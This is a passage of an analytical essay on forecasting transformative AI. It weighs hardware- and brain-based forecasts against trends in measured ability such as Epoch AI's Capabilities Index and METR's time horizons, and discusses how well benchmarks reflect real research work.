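Brain estimates and hardware trends can also support a very late date. In 2023, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AI by 2043 at 0.4%. They meant AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, including physical work. They multiplied the probabilities of ten conditions, each on the assumption that the earlier ones had been met:

- developers find the necessary algorithms (60%)
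- AI can learn new tasks faster than people do (40%)
- running it costs less than $25 an hour for work at a human level (16%)
- cheap and capable robots exist (60%)
- the supply of chips and power grows enough (46%)
- regulation, caution about AI, war, pandemics and economic depression don't derail progress (five conditions, from 70% to 95% each)

The 16%, the lowest number on the list, depends partly on slow progress in hardware. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assumed chips would improve by about 27% a year, which would make computing about 120 times cheaper in 20 years. Epoch AI's figure for 2023 to 2025 is 49%, and at that rate computing would become about 2,900 times cheaper. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range, 36%, is well above 27%. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* likewise uses 35–60%. Three years of data can't settle what will happen over 20, but so far 27% looks too low.

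A more optimistic hardware estimate would not by itself make the forecast favorable to people who expect AI soon. If the cost condition were certain to be met, the overall probability would rise only from 0.4% to 2.5%. If the supply of chips and power were also certain, it would rise to about 5%. The forecast is low mostly because it multiplies the probabilities of so many separate conditions.

This is also the forecast's main weakness. The probabilities should rise as earlier conditions are met, because once human-level algorithms existed, people would have strong reasons to build robots, chip factories and power plants, and would have AI to help. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders tried to account for this, but people find it hard to imagine such a world clearly enough to raise their later estimates by the right amount. If the ten probabilities averaged 80%, the combined probability would be about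 11%.

Another reason to doubt the 16% is that the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score has been falling much faster than the price of chips. The comparison is loose because a benchmark score isn't an hour of human work, but a forecast of running costs based mainly on chip prices will miss most of the decline.

### Right dates for the wrong reasons

Moravec's supercomputer forecast succeeded because, as he expected, the price trend he extended continued. Cotra also forecast computing prices and spending well, but she was wrong about methods, and her smaller errors pushed her forecast date in the same direction instead of offsetting that error.

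Moravec's date for human-level robots could still turn out right, or even too late, although important parts of his reasoning have failed. He thought nobody would use a $20 million machine to create one artificial human when there were already plenty of real ones, so AI would have to wait until a computer as powerful as a brain cost about $1,000. Developers have instead spent far more than $20 million training a single model, because they can copy it and sell its work to millions of people. Moravec understood that training could be copied, and he described factory supercomputers, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, that would do the training. But he didn't conclude that these supercomputers, rather than the robots' cheap computers, might determine how soon AI arrived.

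Moravec also underestimated how much computing training would take. His $1,000 computer, at 100 trillion operations a second, would need about 32,000 years to do the 10^26 FLOP of the largest training runs of 2025. Even the factory supercomputer would need 32 years. This error pushed his forecast earlier, but he also underestimated how much companies would spend on computing, which pushed it later.

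Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029 could come true in a similar way. The $1,000 computer he expected to match the human brain is more than a decade behind schedule, but developers don't need one to train or run a model in a data center.

Some later forecasters have kept Cotra's method of tracking effective compute but dropped her comparison with the brain. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), by the forecasting group behind the AI Futures Model, uses the length of the coding tasks that existing models can complete to estimate how much computing an automated programmer will need.

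## Whether trends in measured ability are better guides

Most errors in hardware-based forecasts have come from inferring AI systems' abilities from computing power. A forecaster can avoid that inference by measuring what AI systems can do over time and extending the trend.

To measure a trend in ability, a forecaster needs a scale that covers many systems over several years. A single marker such as Watson's win isn't enough, and Epoch AI finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, when the best models score too close to 100% to be distinguished. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by linking many benchmarks together. The time horizon, from the evaluation group METR, uses the time people need for a task as its scale.

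### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The index places models and benchmarks on the same scale. Each model has an ability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope s. A model's expected score is:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the difficulty is 150 and the slope is 0.2, a model with an ability of 140 should score 12%, and one with an ability of 160 should score 88%.

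Software estimates the models' abilities and the tests' difficulties together from the known scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, likens the method to item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different tests. A model from 2023 and one from 2026 may have no informative test in common, but models from the years between have taken both easy and hard tests, and their scores make it possible to place the older and newer models on the same scale.

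The units are arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the scale has no maximum. In Epoch AI's data from September 1, 2026, GPT-4 has 126 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June, has the highest score, 162.5, with a 90% interval of 159 to 166. The highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

### METR's time horizon

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed a scale that is easier to interpret. METR pays skilled programmers and other specialists to do a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. An AI agent then tries each task several times. For each model, METR fits a curve to the results:

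ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂ t

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half. The left side of the equation is then zero, so the horizon is 2^(α/β). For the 80% horizon, the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39.

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum thread, gives METR's first time horizons for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%. These imply a logistic slope (β) of about 0.56, so each doubling of a task's length cut GPT-5's odds of success by 43%.

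A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third and always failed at about a third, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The people METR timed came to each task without background, like new hires, so someone who knew the code would have been faster.

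The growth rate depends on the period and on the tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and estimated the trend again:

| Period | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Yearly growth, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

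The first row uses the old estimates for models from before 2023 in both columns, so its agreement is less impressive than it looks.

GPT-4 had a horizon of under 4 minutes on the new tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, had one of 5 hours 20 minutes. METR updated its measurements again in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year.

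### A break that chip prices didn't foretell

Before 2024, the best models improved much more slowly. Epoch AI finds that the index rose by 6 points a year for non-reasoning models, from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The faster rate of 14 points a year began in September 2024 with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. The trend line for reasoning models also starts nearly 5 points above the line for non-reasoning models, a gain that would have taken about nine months at the slower rate.

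The size and date of the break are somewhat uncertain. An Epoch AI analysis with data back to 2021 found that the rate of improvement rose from about 8 to about 15 points a year in April 2024. It also found that METR's trend became 40% faster in October 2024. Both measures therefore suggest that progress sped up that year.

According to Epoch AI, chip performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024. Someone who believed that AI progress follows the falling cost of computing would have had no reason that summer to expect this acceleration, and some reason to expect a slowdown.

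Extrapolating the ability curve wouldn't have predicted the break either. Extending the line for non-reasoning models to June 2026 gives about 144 points, while Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, which that line wouldn't reach until 2029. Extrapolating ability avoids having to estimate how computing translates into ability, but it still assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue to do so at the same rate.

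### ARC-AGI-3

Results on ARC-AGI-3, a hard new benchmark, show how little we can learn about a particular ability from a trend curve. The benchmark tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar interactive environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and frontier models scored under 1%. Eight months later, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% on the standard one, according to ARC Prize results cited in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup.

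Astra used the same model in both runs, so the setup accounts for the 30-point difference. The standard setup is fairer for comparing models, but the adapted one is better evidence of what the model can do when engineers build suitable software around it.

The scores in March gave little basis for predicting this rise, because an S-shaped curve is almost flat near zero, and a score there barely indicates how far a model is from doing well. The general trend helps a little more. At 14 points a year, the frontier gains about 9 points on Epoch AI's index in eight months. For scores to rise from 1% to 70% over those 9 points, a benchmark would need a slope of about 0.6, at which the frontier would take only about six months to get from 10% to 90%. A forecaster who knew the benchmark's slope and difficulty could therefore have expected a sudden rise, but nobody can estimate either while all the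 models score close to zero.

The cost curve was even less informative. At 49% a year, chips gain about 30% in performance per dollar in eight months, but that figure doesn't help predict whether a benchmark will be solved soon or last for years.

### Are the scales real?

When a benchmark saturates, its makers have to add harder tasks, and the choice of tasks can change the trend. METR's 2026 revision shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, mostly by lowering its estimates for older models and raising them for recent ones. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. By May 2026, it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable, so the longer tasks in the November update matter.

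In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 either way. Such an error wouldn't change the growth rate if it multiplied every horizon by the same amount. But if METR gave its harder tasks to better programmers, the long tasks are harder than their recorded times suggest, and the trend could be wrong too.

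Equal steps on METR's time-horizon scale may not be equal steps in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. It found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks, while difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes outside that range. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

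This weakens the trend for 2023 and 2024, when the best models were crossing the flat stretch, but it can't explain the growth since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, had a horizon of an hour, and nine months later Opus 4.5's was more than five times as long. Both horizons lie outside the flat stretch, and together they give a doubling time of about 113 days. Nguyen and Fithian themselves don't dispute the exponential growth.

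Horizons also differ between kinds of task. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to mathematical programming puzzles. It treats the results as summaries of one benchmark, not as fixed properties of a model. The results depend on which people set the baseline and which tasks are included.

Epoch AI's index is more abstract, so it is harder to check against outside evidence. Still, models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 even between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. This is decent evidence for a general ability that one number can summarize. But a rank correlation only measures how similarly two benchmarks order the models, while a forecast also depends on how far apart the models are.

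The two scales are consistent. When Epoch AI launched its index, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's figure for the years since 2023. The same progress is a straight line on one scale and an exponential on the other, so whether the curve shows AI "growing exponentially" depends partly on the choice of units.

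### Easy scoring and expensive answers

Benchmark makers prefer tasks that a program can score. Developers also prefer such tasks for training, because reinforcement learning works best when software can check each answer. Models therefore get the most practice on the kind of task that appears in benchmarks, and their measured ability may rise faster than their ability at other work.

METR's November 2026 update added tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. In another, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

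Todd (2026), in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*, replies that being worse at something is different from improving slowly at it. He estimates that AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check, and he found few kinds of task where it isn't improving quickly. METR has likewise found similar exponential trends outside software, though with very different time horizons. This is a good reply to people who think judgment is a permanent barrier. It is less helpful for predicting dates, because Todd allows that research taste and conceptual reasoning may be improving more slowly than average, and those could be what AI research needs most.

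Developers can also get higher scores by spending more on each answer, and the cost of running the best models has been rising. METR checks that each model has enough tokens to finish its tasks, so the time horizon measures ability with a generous token budget. OpenAI's heaviest users of coding agents run up computing bills of up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

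A generous budget is appropriate for testing what AI can do at all, and an expensive ability usually becomes cheap within a few years. But extending the curve of test scores into the future can mislead. If part of its slope comes from rising spending per answer, the curve will rise more slowly once spending levels off, and forecasters can't tell from the scores alone how large that part is.

### Benchmarks and real work

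In 2026, AI companies began to publish figures on how well agents do the work of the companies' own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern" that could do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI expected overall progress to lag behind its measures of coding and experiments, because research has other bottlenecks.

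*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026), the company's November report, found uneven results. According to Udinmwen's summary, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference.

The 46% implies a 50% time horizon of roughly two hours on OpenAI's own research, compared with about a work week on METR's tasks. If the durations are comparable, that is a 20-fold gap. At one doubling every 3.6 months, the gap would take about 16 months to close.

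At 80% reliability, the gap is wider. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with horizons he inferred from the same models' scores on Epoch AI's index. The internal horizons were 33 times shorter at OpenAI and 41 times shorter at Google, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes.

One criticism that Naam responds to is that some real tasks are impossible. This matters more than it might seem. Suppose that 19% of the tasks researchers hand over will fail however short they are, perhaps because the instructions are wrong. To succeed 80% of the time overall, an agent must then complete nearly 99% of the rest:

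0.80 ÷ 0.81 = 0.988

With the β implied by GPT-5's results, raising the required success rate from 80% to 98.8% makes the horizon about 39 times shorter, which would explain the whole gap at OpenAI. Nobody has shown that the share is 19%, and at 15% the horizon would be only about 5 times shorter. But an 80% horizon of 12 minutes is weak evidence that agents can't handle longer work.

Naam also found that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend. This is harder to explain, because a fixed share of impossible tasks would lower the horizon without slowing its growth. If the gap between benchmarks and real work stays constant, the benchmark curve still predicts real work with a delay, but it predicts very little if the gap keeps widening. Four months of figures from one company are too few to tell which is happening. The horizon may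 also have grown slowly because tasks of the same length became harder. OpenAI's September report suggests that researchers were giving agents increasingly complex tasks.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) avoids that problem by keeping the task fixed. Participants had eight hours to make a script for training models run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February, or Claude Fable 5, from June. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast.

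On Epoch AI's index, the two models are 7.5 points apart, which corresponds to a time horizon nearly three times as long. Some of the benchmark gain therefore carried over to people's work, but less than proportionally. The study was a pilot with a single task, and the running time of a script is about as easy to score as anything on a benchmark.

### How past extrapolations did

The time horizon has existed only since March 2025, so its forecasting record is short. At the start of 2026, the long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that she predicted 24 hours instead, with a 20th percentile of 15 and an 80th percentile of 40, because recent progress looked faster. In February, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours, and she raised her guess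 for the end of the year to over 100 hours.

If a work week is 40 hours, METR's November result for GPT-6 Astra is at the top of her original range and well below her revised guess. Either forecast could still look better, because the year isn't over, newer models have come out, and METR has changed its tasks. So far, the plain trend line has been too low by about a factor of two.

Forecasters who expected a sharp acceleration in 2025 were wrong in the other direction. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen reasonably strong arguments that progress would reach an 8-hour horizon by that August, but GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. A commenter on tdo's thread pointed out that a curve in the *AI 2027* scenario reached 4 hours at 80% reliability by the end of 2025, while GPT-5's horizon at that reliability was 25 minutes. If the ratio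 between Opus 4.5's two horizons was the same as GPT-5's, its 80% horizon was about one hour at the end of the year.

Epoch AI's index allows a longer test. A straight line through the first six reasoning models to set a record, ending with GPT-5 in August 2025, rises 14 points a year and reaches 162.0 in June 2026, compared with Claude Fable 5's actual score of 162.5. All seven record-setting models after GPT-5 were within 2.4 points of the line, or about two months of progress. This test is somewhat generous because it uses scores that Epoch AI estimated with later data and starts just after a break in the trend that forecasters at the time had to recognize. Epoch AI's own line reaches 170 on January 1, 2027, with a 90% range of 166 to 176 for a model that sets a record then.

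These errors are only a few months long, but the forecasts cover only about a year. Kurzweil's hardware-based forecast of a $6,000 computer looked 20 years ahead, and the computer is on course to arrive 15 years late. Comparing growth rates is fairer, and by that measure extending the ability curve did hardly any better than forecasting from hardware. Cotra's 2020 model and its successor projected that effective compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold, which is 1.9 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. METR's long-run trend had the horizon doubling every 6.4 months, and it is now doubling every 3.6, which is 1.8 times as fast.

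The advantage of extrapolating from measured ability is that errors in the starting level matter less. If METR's time horizons are all wrong by a factor of 2.3, the forecast date shifts by about four months at the current pace. A thousandfold error in an estimate of the brain's computing power shifts a forecast based on it by 17 years.

Predicting a date for human-level AI still requires choosing a time horizon that would qualify, and nobody knows which one would. Going from a work week to a work year of 2,000 hours takes 5.6 doublings, or about 20 months at the current rate and three years at the long-run rate. Cotra doubts that the scale means much at that length, because most year-long software projects are collections of shorter tasks that a team can divide up. Agents that reliably do 80-hour tasks might therefore already manage such projects, but they might not if dividing up a six-month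 project well takes two months of work.
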